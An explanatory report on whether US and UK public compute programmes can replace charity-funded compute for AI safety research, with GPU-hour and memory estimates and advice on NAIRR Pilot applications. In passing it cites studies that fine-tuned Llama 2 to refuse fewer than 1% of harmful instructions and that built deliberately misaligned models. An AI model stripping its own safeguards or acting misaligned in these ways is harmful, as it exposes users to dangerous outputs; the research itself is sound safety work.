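# Can government research compute replace donor-funded compute in AI safety research?

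## Public compute and donor-funded compute

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can come to behave harmfully and how to prevent it. Much of the work is experimental and needs expensive hardware. Staff at the large AI companies use their employers' machines, but researchers at universities, non-profits and small institutes need other sources. Some use public compute, meaning computing time, cloud credits or model access that a government programme gives researchers free of charge. Others rely on donor-funded compute, meaning the same resources when charitable funders pay for them by giving cash, credits or time on a cluster they support.

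The United States and the United Kingdom both run public programmes that allocate time on AI supercomputers, while charities pay for much of the compute that safety researchers outside AI companies use. If those researchers can get compute from a government for free, the charities' money might do more good elsewhere. But it is not obvious that they can get it when they need it, even though the programmes exist.

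### GPUs, GPU-hours and allocations

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also works well for modern AI models, which consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists September 2024 prices of about $1,300 for an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU with 24 GB of memory, $19,000 for an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, and $30,000 for the newer H100. Memory matters as well as speed, because a model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which then need fast connections between them. A cluster is a set of machines with such connections.

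Most programmes count compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, whether or not it is in use. Some GPUs do much more work in an hour than others, so an offer of 1,000 GPU-hours means little unless the type of GPU is known. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academics would need to train Pythia-1B, a small language model originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days (4,608 GPU-hours). With well-tuned software, training would take 18 days on four A100s (1,728 GPU-hours) or eight days on four H100s (768 GPU-hours). They extrapolated these figures from a few timed training steps and did not complete the runs.

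An allocation is a fixed amount of compute that a programme awards to a named project for a fixed period. A team with 5,000 GPU-hours to use within a year could run eight GPUs continuously for about 26 days, or one GPU for about seven months.

### Why safety researchers need them

Some safety researchers don't need their own GPUs, because they can send questions to a company's model over the internet, through an API, and study the answers. Other experiments require control of the model itself.

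Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is one of these. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs a shared cluster for safety researchers, lists a project in which Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two co-authors spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. For example, a researcher might record the numbers inside a model while it processes true and false statements, and look for a pattern that separates the two.

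Both kinds of work usually depend on open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) researchers can download, retrain and inspect. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's open-weight Llama family was the most used in the papers it examined. The download may be free, but researchers still need GPUs. The Llama 2 project shows that GPU costs can be small, but they grow with the size of the model and the number of repetitions. The Center for AI Safety says that the expense and difficulty of running large models keep many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work.

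### Who supplies the compute

Academics already get compute from several sources. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists workstations and small clusters in individual laboratories, shared campus machines, commercial cloud services and national supercomputers.

The main public programme for AI in the United States is the NAIRR Pilot, an NSF-coordinated trial version of a National AI Research Resource that began in January 2024. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The British counterpart, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), gives academic and industrial users access to two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University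 of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page.

Public compute is patchier elsewhere. The main body in the European Union is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating states that buys and runs shared supercomputers. Its AI Factories are centres that offer machine time and technical help. Eligibility depends on where an applicant's organisation is established and on the terms of each call, so a team would need to check the current call before planning an experiment that relies on an AI Factory. In Switzerland, an academic told Khandelwal and colleagues in 2024 that the Swiss AI Initiative would soon provide H100s for all the country's universities, and the researchers checked and put the number at 10,000. A respondent from Oman said that finding GPUs in the Middle East was "challenging". A foreign charity may be a more realistic source of compute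 for someone in that position.

Donors supply compute in several forms, and cash is the most flexible. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced in 2025 that it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research, with grants ranging from quick funding for API credits to seed funding for new organisations. Donors also give credits, which are prepaid use of a particular cloud or model provider. Shared clusters provide more, since the donor pays for the machines and often for staff to maintain them. The Center for AI Safety's cluster has a dedicated support team and 256 A100s, in 32 machines of eight according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme combines grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, with desks in San Francisco or Berlin and access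 to private clusters. Both individuals and organisations may apply, though Foresight gives priority to people who will work in person at one of its hubs. A few schemes mix public and charitable money, including the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

People disagree about whether donors should supply machines or just give money. *Just Compute* proposed a charity that would buy chips and give researchers time on them. It drew the obvious objection that grantees should prefer money, which they can spend on any cloud, or on something else if compute is not the real shortage. That seems right as far as it goes, but renting can cost far more than buying. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve for five years on Amazon's cloud. The purchase price leaves out staff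 and electricity, and the saving disappears if the machine sits idle. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes cloud computing as prohibitively expensive for leading-edge research but attractive for short bursts of heavy use, which is how many fine-tuning projects run.

### How scarce compute is

The most familiar figures come from a survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran for three weeks in April 2024. They circulated it by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and received responses from 50 researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. The survey covered the compute available to one person or project, not the total a department owned. The typical academic could use four GPUs for days at a time, while better-supplied respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had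 no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower, and one respondent described waiting two to three days for a GPU.

The survey's fifty respondents heard of it through friends and social media, so they are not a representative sample, and people with a grievance about compute may have been more likely to answer. The result is also dated, although Allen and Taufer still quote it. It does fit an earlier and larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), whose respondents came from industry as well as universities. Of those respondents, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs, and 57.4% had been unable to run some experiments for lack of resources.

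Newer figures suggest that the number of GPUs researchers use has risen slowly, while the GPUs themselves have become much more powerful. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and analysed papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covered 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among papers that stated their GPU count, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, and only 11.7% of the 2025 papers reported nine or more. Over the same period, the theoretical computing speed of the median paper's hardware rose almost fourteenfold.

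Neither study measures how much compute researchers need. Both include industry papers and look mainly at finished, published research, so they mostly miss projects that failed for lack of GPUs. Published GPU counts can also be too low. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.

The shortage is very uneven. Harvard's Kempner Institute can offer nearly 400 H200s, a newer chip than the H100, for large reservations, and its staff say very few universities can match this for a single project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, including those that serve its customers.

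There is respectable evidence that compute is not the main thing holding academics back. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success. *Resource Democratization*, which reports on more than 500 participants, likewise found more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and industry. The survey team's explanation, given to the AI research news site AIhub, was that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields that need little. Chen and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in a paper's reported GPU capability was associated with a gain of only 3.5 percentage points in its citation ranking.

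These findings are evidence against the claim that free GPUs would transform academic AI as a whole. They seem to be weaker evidence about safety research, which none of the surveys examined separately. A researcher who wants to know how a large model behaves cannot always study a small one instead without changing the question. A survey of current projects will also miss the unmet need of researchers who adapted by choosing topics that need less compute.

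### When public compute replaces donor money

Public compute replaces donor money for a project only if the team is eligible, the award arrives in time, the machine suits the work and the supply lasts. If each condition held for four projects in five, independently of the others, public compute would replace donor money for only about two projects in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

Eligibility depends mostly on where researchers work and for whom. The call for proposals on Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page lists AI safety as a focus area, but only US-based researchers at US-based institutions can apply, and applications from personal email addresses are rejected. An independent researcher with no employer is therefore ineligible, however good their idea is.

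How much a wait for compute matters depends on the length of the project. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days, so a three-month wait would be about three-quarters as long as the research itself. Donors can be slow too. Foresight says its reviews take about three months after the deadline. A fair comparison is therefore between the public award and a grant that the team could actually get.

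A free and promptly available machine may still be unsuitable for an experiment because it has too little memory per GPU or runs software that the team's code does not support. Some researchers are also limited by access to models rather than GPUs. Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection to an unreleased company model and soon hit its usage limits. Supercomputer time would not help them because they do not have the model's weights.

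Researchers need lasting access to compute because one experiment usually leads to another. NAIRR Pilot awards run for twelve months, and a team that has built its methods around a public machine may need a donor when its allocation ends. Donor-funded compute can also become unavailable. By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety was accepting new outside applications for its cluster only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

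A funder who supports many projects needs an overall measure as well as a judgement on each project. The displacement share is the fraction of donor-funded compute that public programmes would have supplied in time to be useful. If a charity pays for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its grantees could have got 30,000 of them from a government programme in time, the displacement share is 30%. The charity could have spent the money for those 30,000 GPU-hours on something else without harming the research.

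## Estimating what a safety project needs

A researcher who applies for compute, whether to a government or to a donor, has to turn a plan of experiments into a quantity. For work on GPUs the calculation is:

GPU-hours = GPUs × hours per run × number of runs, plus a margin

Forty runs that each use two GPUs for three hours need 240 GPU-hours, before adding a margin. A short trial on the same type of GPU gives a reasonable estimate of the hours per run. The number of runs is easier to get wrong, because every new comparison multiplies it. Testing three models under four conditions takes 12 runs, and repeating each run with five random seeds (starting points for the random parts of training) brings the total to 60.

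The margin covers runs that crash and exploratory runs that never reach the paper. Published totals are a poor guide to its size because many exclude this work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), an interpretability paper, reports 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200s and states that the figure excludes exploratory runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) estimates that the whole project used two to three times the compute of the reported experiments. That is one team's rough estimate for one kind of work, and a team repeating a known method could probably manage with less. Tripling the planned total still seems a sensible default for small experiments.

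### How model size sets the memory needed

A run needs at least enough GPUs to fit the model in their memory. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the GPUs must hold several numbers for each one. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) gives the usual breakdown. The parameter takes two bytes, and its gradient, which the software uses to adjust the parameter, takes another two. AdamW, the standard optimiser, takes 12 more: four for a high-precision copy of the parameter and eight for running averages of past gradients and their squares. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB per billion parameters.

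By this rule, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB of memory, or two 80 GB GPUs. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 1,120 GB, a figure that *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) also gives. That requires at least 14 of these GPUs, which in practice means two eight-GPU machines. The rule leaves out activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. They take more memory when the texts are longer or the model processes more of them at once.

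Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W with k rows and n columns. LoRA adds two tables, A with k rows and r columns and B with r rows and n columns, and the output becomes XW + αXAB, where α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is a small number such as 16 or 32. If k and n are both 4,096 and r is 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers in that layer instead of 16.8 million.

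Frozen parameters need no gradients or optimiser memory, so they take only two bytes each. Zhu and colleagues put the total for Llama 3.1 70B at 142 GB with a rank of 16. Two 80 GB GPUs could barely hold that, with little room for activations, so four would be a safer request. QLoRA, a variant, stores the frozen parameters in four bits each, which reduces them to about 35 GB and lets the model fit on one large GPU.

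The 16-byte rule can also overstate the need. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) measured peak memory during full fine-tuning with AdamW at 50.9 GiB for Llama 2 7B and 63.6 GiB for Qwen3-8B (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). That is roughly eight bytes per parameter, because the optimiser took four bytes per parameter instead of 12. Qwen3-8B therefore fitted on one 80 GB GPU.

Adapters save memory more reliably than they save time, since every piece of text still passes through the whole model. Zhu and colleagues found that adding LoRA cut processing speed by about 40% compared with the frozen model, mainly because the GPU kept moving large tables in and out of memory. Their own software made LoRA training 1.47 times as fast on average as Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, so a run time copied from another paper may be wrong for a team using different software. Adapters may also give different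 results from full fine-tuning. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) notes that LoRA often performs worse, and proposes full fine-tuning with small batches and a lighter optimiser, which needs about the same memory as LoRA. A team studying what ordinary training does to a model should consider that method before choosing adapters.

### A sweep of adapter fine-tunes

Many safety experiments train the same model repeatedly on slightly different data and compare how the resulting models behave. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a typical case, studies how training on narrowly bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely. Each fine-tune used LoRA on a single H100 or H200 and took 20 to 75 minutes, depending on the model.

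A sweep of three models, four kinds of training data and five seeds requires 60 runs. At 75 minutes each on one GPU, training takes 75 GPU-hours. If generating test answers takes another hour per trained model, the total is 135 GPU-hours, and tripling it gives about 400. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, with four GPUs, could finish in a little over four days. Researchers often use a closed model to grade the answers, in this case Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so there may also be a small API bill.

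Larger models raise the estimate. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used LoRA to create deliberately misaligned models, with five seeds per configuration for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, citing limited compute. If a 70-billion-parameter run took four GPUs for eight hours (an assumed figure), four kinds of data with five seeds each would need 640 GPU-hours before any margin. Using one seed would reduce that to 128, but the team could not then tell a real effect from chance variation between runs.

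The smaller sweep mainly needs quick interactive access, because each run is short and the researcher usually wants to see one result before choosing the next experiment. If every one-hour job waits two days in a queue, ten successive experiments take about three weeks, even if the allocation has plenty of GPU-hours left.

### Sparse autoencoders and their storage

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a language model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. To train one, they run a large body of text through the language model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit the autoencoder to reproduce them.

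Training often accounts for a small share of a project's compute. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a team trained four autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each used 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took about 12 hours on one H100. Twelve more, trained on 300 million tokens each, took three hours each, so training all 16 took about 84 GPU-hours. The team also saved copies of the autoencoders at many points during training and ran six evaluations on each copy, which took 500 to 650 GPU-hours. Experiments on artificial data and repeated benchmark runs added about 120 GPU-hours.

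The reported work therefore used about 700 to 850 GPU-hours. Applying the team's own multiplier of two to three gives roughly 1,400 to 2,600 GPU-hours for the full project. An applicant who budgeted only for training would have requested 84 GPU-hours. No experiment used more than one GPU at a time, so a team could run them on whichever GPUs were free.

Storage is harder to improvise. The space for recorded activations is:

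bytes = tokens × width of the layer × bytes per number × number of layers

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used activations from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B on one billion tokens. Each token's activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, so at the paper's two bytes per number, storing them all would take about 8.2 TB. SAELens, a popular library for this work, uses four bytes by default according to *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), which would double the figure. According to the same paper, the disk must also deliver over 1 GiB per second to keep the GPUs busy for a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B. Reading 8.2 TB takes about two hours at that rate, but would take about 23 hours at 100 MB per second.

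A team can avoid storing activations on disk by computing them during training, but it must then recompute them for every new autoencoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for a related method, found that storing activations is much more efficient when researchers reuse them. The library's compression shrank the files by a factor of up to 3.6. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that storing a smaller sample and training on it repeatedly cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in the settings tested. At those ratios, an 8.2 TB store would shrink to between 0.13 and 1 TB.

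Compression may affect research results, though. In *How Small Can We Go?*, researchers rounded the numbers in a store of 20 million tokens from four bytes each to two and retrained the autoencoder. Only 60.6% of the original features reappeared, compared with 99.98% after the smallest possible change to a single number. The new features were not necessarily worse, since autoencoders also differ from one random seed to another. But a team that wants to compare features across runs should use the same storage format throughout.

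A project that stores activations is limited by storage, so an applicant should check the disk quota before the GPU count. If the team computes activations as it goes, the limit is total GPU-hours. Very large projects need far more storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, more than 13,000 times as much as in the example above, to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models.

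### Pretraining a model to test a safety intervention

Fine-tuning a finished model can't fully answer questions about what a model learns during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens to find out whether text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI affects how a model acts. They used 256 GH200s, chips that each combine an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. One model took about 20,000 GPU-hours from start to finish, and they put the cost at $35,000.

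A common rule of thumb for a first estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. This model therefore needs 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Tice and colleagues achieved about 449 trillion operations per second on each GPU. Dividing the total by that rate gives roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, 30% below the reported figure, so an applicant who requested only that much would have run out before the end. Part of the gap is that the reported 20,000 hours include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions.

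Training four models at 20,000 GPU-hours each takes 80,000 GPU-hours. Tripling that to cover exploratory work would be hard to justify, so that work has to happen on smaller models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, using 32 H100s for six to seven days per variant, or about 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours. Even that is a lot for a trial, so shorter runs would have to settle most of the design. Allowing for one failed full-size run brings the request for the larger study to 100,000 GPU-hours.

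Reusing earlier training reduces the compute a project needs. Tice and colleagues started their unmodified baseline from a saved model that an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), had pretrained. They also tested variants that differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, one-eleventh of the training text. If compute scales with tokens, each variant would add about 1,800 GPU-hours, plus post-training. They still lacked the compute to repeat the experiments with several random seeds.

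The limiting factor here is the need for many GPUs at once. Using 20,000 GPU-hours takes a little over three days on 256 GPUs but 104 days on eight, and training four models in succession on eight would take more than a year. The GPUs also need fast connections, because they work on different batches of text and must constantly combine their results. The earlier project had 128 H100s, and a $476,000 compute contract covered all its pretraining.

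### Evaluating a closed model through its API

When researchers test a closed model through its API, the company's machines do the computing and the researchers pay by the token. The estimate becomes:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × number of runs

Most tokens are usually input when a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task, because the software resends the growing history at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance tasks, five attempts at each of 40 tasks used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. That cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models hosted by outside companies, and would cost about $57 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At the prices that *CLASHarness* (2026) lists for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output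 tokens, the same volume would cost $114.

Longer tests cost far more. *CLASHarness* covers conflicts between AI agents that operate computers. Its 600 rounds cost $11,737 across ten models and took 87,493 API calls. GPT-6 Astra, which was allowed more steps, would add an estimated $3,003 for 663 million tokens. That estimate includes a discount on the 62% of input that the company had recently processed and could reuse. A team planning one such evaluation of Astra would ask for about $9,000 if it tripled the estimate to allow for pilots and mistakes.

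Some researchers use monthly subscriptions instead of paying by the token. For *FutureSim* (2026), a long test of forecasting agents, the team ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and guessed that the API might have cost ten times as much. This could save a funder money, but subscriptions have usage limits, which the company can change during a project.

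The main need is API credits, though there may also be a small GPU bill. *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents that build interactive simulations from video, used about $9,700 of API calls and 286 hours on an L40S, a cheaper data-centre GPU. One L40S could do the GPU work in 12 days.

### Why GPUs cannot replace access to a closed model

Outsiders cannot run a closed model on their own GPUs because the company keeps its parameters private, and training a substitute does not solve this problem. Tice and colleagues trained models for about 20,000 GPU-hours each. These models were often comparable to Llama 2, released in 2023, and the team describes them as well behind the frontier. The models could not handle the long documents and tool use that more realistic safety tests require, so the team relied on multiple-choice questions.

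Researchers can sometimes use an open-weight model in place of a proprietary one. A finding on Qwen or Llama is real evidence about whether a certain kind of training data can make language models in general deceptive, but only tests on GPT-6 Astra can establish whether it deceives its users.

An ordinary API returns a model's answers but not its activations, so API credits are not enough for interpretability research on a closed model. That research needs the company's cooperation, which neither supercomputer time nor grant money can provide. Applicants should list GPU time and model access as separate needs, and funders should not count an award of one as meeting the other.

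### From GPU-hours to machines

Large allocations are easier to judge as a number of GPUs running continuously, which is the GPU-hours divided by the hours in the period. Three months have about 2,190 hours, so 10,000 GPU-hours in that time is about 4.6 GPUs. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1.4 million GPU-hours is about 160 GPUs.

The table applies the three-month conversion to the four examples, with their margins.

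| Project | Request | Average GPUs over three months | GPUs at one time | Binding need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 adapter fine-tunes | 400 GPU-hours | 0.2 | 1 | Quick interactive access |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2,600 GPU-hours | 1.2 | 1 | Storage |
| Four pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters | 100,000 GPU-hours | 46 | 256 | Many GPUs at once |
| Closed-model evaluation | $9,000 | 0 | 0 | API credits |

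An award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover the first project 25 times over and the second nearly four times, but only half the compute needed to pretrain one model. Average use also doesn't show how many GPUs a project needs at its peak. A team allowed to use 256 GPUs at once would use up the award in 39 hours, while a team limited to four would need slightly more than three months.

### Does more compute lead to more published work?

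Hao and colleagues looked for a connection between compute and research quality in work on foundation models, which could help applicants and funders judge whether a larger request would produce better research. They found 5,889 papers on foundation models among 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences, and added about 600 that had been rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR. Their author survey covered 312 papers.

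Papers that used more GPUs tended to get more citations, but the link was modest. It was stronger for total computing speed, which also reflects how powerful the GPUs are. At ICLR, accepted papers had on average more GPUs, more total computing speed and larger teams than rejected ones, although the two groups overlapped heavily. The clearest difference was that pretraining papers used significantly more GPUs than papers on later training or on the use of finished models. GPU use did not differ significantly between universities and companies.

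These are correlations, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a well-known institution may bring both more GPUs and more citations. The data are also incomplete. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and the researchers used the language model GPT-4o mini to extract the figures. In the surveyed group, it found a GPU count for 116 papers, while authors supplied one for 288. The comparison with rejected papers uses only ICLR data, because none of the other conferences publishes its rejections.

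The study gives little reason to request more GPUs than an experiment needs, and its result on pretraining supports sizing a request by the type of work. Among the roughly 1,000 papers that named a type of funder, about 85% had government money and 10% had foundation money. Those shares cover all kinds of funding, not just compute, and all foundation-model research. Charities may well pay for a larger share of safety research.

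## Applying for US public compute

The NAIRR Pilot accepts research requests year-round, in proposals of up to three pages. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) set out the rules in January 2026. They differ little from those that *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explained with worked examples four months earlier.

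The main change since January is who runs the programme. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The application process seems to be the same for now. Two days after the announcement, Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post from a grant-search company, still described a monthly allocation cycle. An abrupt break is also unlikely because Maytal Dahan, who presented the January rules, is one of the new center's leaders. But the center will build a new portal and take over some of the pilot's work, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), so applicants should check the live instructions just before they submit.

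### Who can apply

A project must have an AI component, and every user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Universities and non-profits of any size qualify. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's copy of the May 2024 call also includes government agencies, as well as start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Dahan and colleagues say only that commercial entities "may be eligible", so a for-profit safety company without a federal grant should ask whether it qualifies before writing a proposal.

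Citizenship rarely matters, because most of the machines are open to foreign nationals who work through American organisations. Applicants do have to list every team member, including students, and a few federal facilities ask for citizenship.

Researchers with charitable funding can also apply. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists foundations and non-profits among the funders of the pilot's researchers. Applicants must declare related grants, and reviewers consider whether a team needs what the pilot offers, so a team that already has a compute grant from a donor should explain why that grant isn't enough.

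Three groups common in AI safety have a harder time:

- **Independent researchers** cannot apply alone. They could join a project led by someone at a university or non-profit, but they would need to work through that organisation. Whether an unpaid affiliation is enough is a question for the pilot's help desk or its monthly office hours.
- **New non-profits** are eligible, but reviewers also look for experience with similar work at a similar scale. A group with no track record can build one on a smaller allocation first. A group that doesn't yet exist as a legal organisation might apply through a host institution, with the pilot's agreement.
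- **Teams with members abroad** can apply only for the members who work through a US organisation. If two researchers work at a Californian non-profit and a third at a British university, the two in California can run the experiments, but the third cannot have an account.

Eligibility is less clear for a remote employee of an American non-profit who lives in Berlin. The research rule concerns the organisation's location, whereas the rule for university courses also requires teachers and students to be physically in the United States. This suggests the employee might qualify, but individual machines have their own restrictions, so the team should get an answer in writing before designing a project around that person.

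### The duty to publish

NAIRR results must be open. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page, teams should publish their findings and make all project products publicly available "to the extent possible". They also send short progress updates after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end. The pilot's website lists each lead researcher with information about the allocation.

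This is no burden for most safety research, since the researchers want to publish anyway. It could be awkward for a team that would rather not release the weights of a deliberately harmful model it trained, or a reliable method it found for removing a model's safeguards. The words "to the extent possible" leave some room to withhold such things. NSF has also publicised a project that developed an attack on AI coding assistants, so findings about how to break a system are acceptable in themselves. But a team that expects to keep most of its results private should use other compute, and one that expects to withhold a single model should say so in the proposal.

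### Writing the three-page request

The proposal has four parts. The first takes a page or slightly more and covers the scientific goal, the method, the timetable and the plan for publishing. The second takes about a page and estimates the compute and storage needed. The third and fourth fill the remaining space and describe the help the team needs from the machine's staff, and the team's experience and readiness. A CV and a list of references go in separate files.

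Many applicants mistakenly write an ordinary grant proposal. Reviewers already assume that research is worthwhile in general, and want to know whether the team can start using the requested machine now. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to submit only when they are ready to use the resources immediately. They also list failing to connect the request to the planned experiments as a common mistake, and advise applicants to "show your math!"

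Michael and Middelkoop give a sample request that fails on this point. The applicant asks for 18,000 node-hours on a machine that, by the applicant's count, has four A100s per node, which comes to 72,000 GPU-hours. To support this, the applicant cites earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each and at most 5,600 in total, but doesn't account for the rest. The applicant also asks for 40 TB of storage, though the named datasets come to about 10 TB.

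A sample rated as excellent starts from a measurement in the team's previous work, where training the model once took about 500 hours on an A100. The new project has four tasks, which need 40, 40, 100 and 20 training runs, for a total of 200 runs or 100,000 A100-hours. The team puts half the work on GPUs, which takes 50,000 GPU-hours, and half on a different type of accelerator that it counts as twice as fast, which takes 25,000 hours. A reviewer can check every step and see how dropping a task would change the total.

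Requests for API credits follow the same pattern. Another sample rated as excellent asks for $16,000 of OpenAI credits over a year, based on 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. At the listed prices of $5 and $15 per million tokens, the monthly cost is $1,375, not the $1,335 in the sample. The excellent rating despite this small error suggests that reviewers care more about a clear method than an exact total.

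For the sweep of 60 adapter fine-tunes described earlier, the 135 GPU-hours of planned runs are easy to set out in this way. It is harder to justify raising the total to 400 to cover failed runs and exploration. The team can do this with a log from a previous project that records how many GPU-hours it used for each hour of runs reported in the paper. If the team has only a rule of thumb, the reviewers may recommend a smaller award.

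### How reviewers choose projects and machines

At least two reviewers read each proposal, and larger or more complex requests may get more. They consider six things:

- how well the project fits the pilot's focus areas;
- whether the team is ready and likely to make progress soon;
- whether the technical approach is feasible;
- whether the team needs resources that the pilot offers;
- the team's relevant knowledge and experience;
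- whether the estimate is justified.

A matching committee then assigns the successful projects to machines. It includes representatives of every organisation that supplies resources, and it can change the amount of compute or offer a different machine, depending on the reviewers' advice and what is available. Teams should therefore say which types of GPU their code can run on, since a project that can use several is easier to match.

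The membership of this committee matters for some safety research because OpenAI and Anthropic both supply resources to the pilot, so their representatives may see proposals to test their own models. Applicants can choose to keep their proposals hidden from the companies only if they request just government-funded resources, which means giving up free company credits. A team planning a critical evaluation of a closed model may prefer to pay for API access with donor money, so that the company doesn't learn about the study in advance.

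### From submission to first job

Reviewers meet roughly monthly, with a soft deadline on the 15th. Successful applicants hear within three months, and setting up their accounts takes another one to three weeks. In 2024 Argonne gave a faster schedule, with decisions by the end of the month for teams that applied by the 15th.

If that older schedule still holds in a good month, a team that submits on the 15th could get its decision in about two weeks and run its first job a week later, for a best case of about three weeks. In the worst case, the decision takes the full three months and setup takes three weeks, for a total of about 16 weeks. If the three months run from the review rather than the submission, a team that just misses the 15th might wait another month, for a total of about 20 weeks. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted less than 18 weeks.

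These figures assume that the first proposal succeeds. They also leave out any time that jobs then spend in the machine's queue.

Start-up projects are much quicker. They give a team a capped amount of time on one resource for up to three months. The applicant fills in an online form and can attach a one-page document. Reviewers respond within two weeks, and setup usually takes another one to three, so the first job usually runs within five weeks of submission.

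The track is mainly for teams to learn how a machine works and time a few runs before requesting a larger allocation, but it may be enough for a whole study. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a start-up allocation at Cornell University that supported KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots. The researchers trained and tested several systems and presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A 400-GPU-hour sweep of adapters seems well suited to this track if it fits under the cap for the chosen machine.

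NAIRR also offers sandbox projects, which Granted describes as isolated environments for experimentation. They sound better suited to trying out tools than to completing a planned set of runs. A researcher with a definite experiment should first apply for a start-up project, because its length and review time are clear, and check the sandbox's limits on the portal before relying on it.

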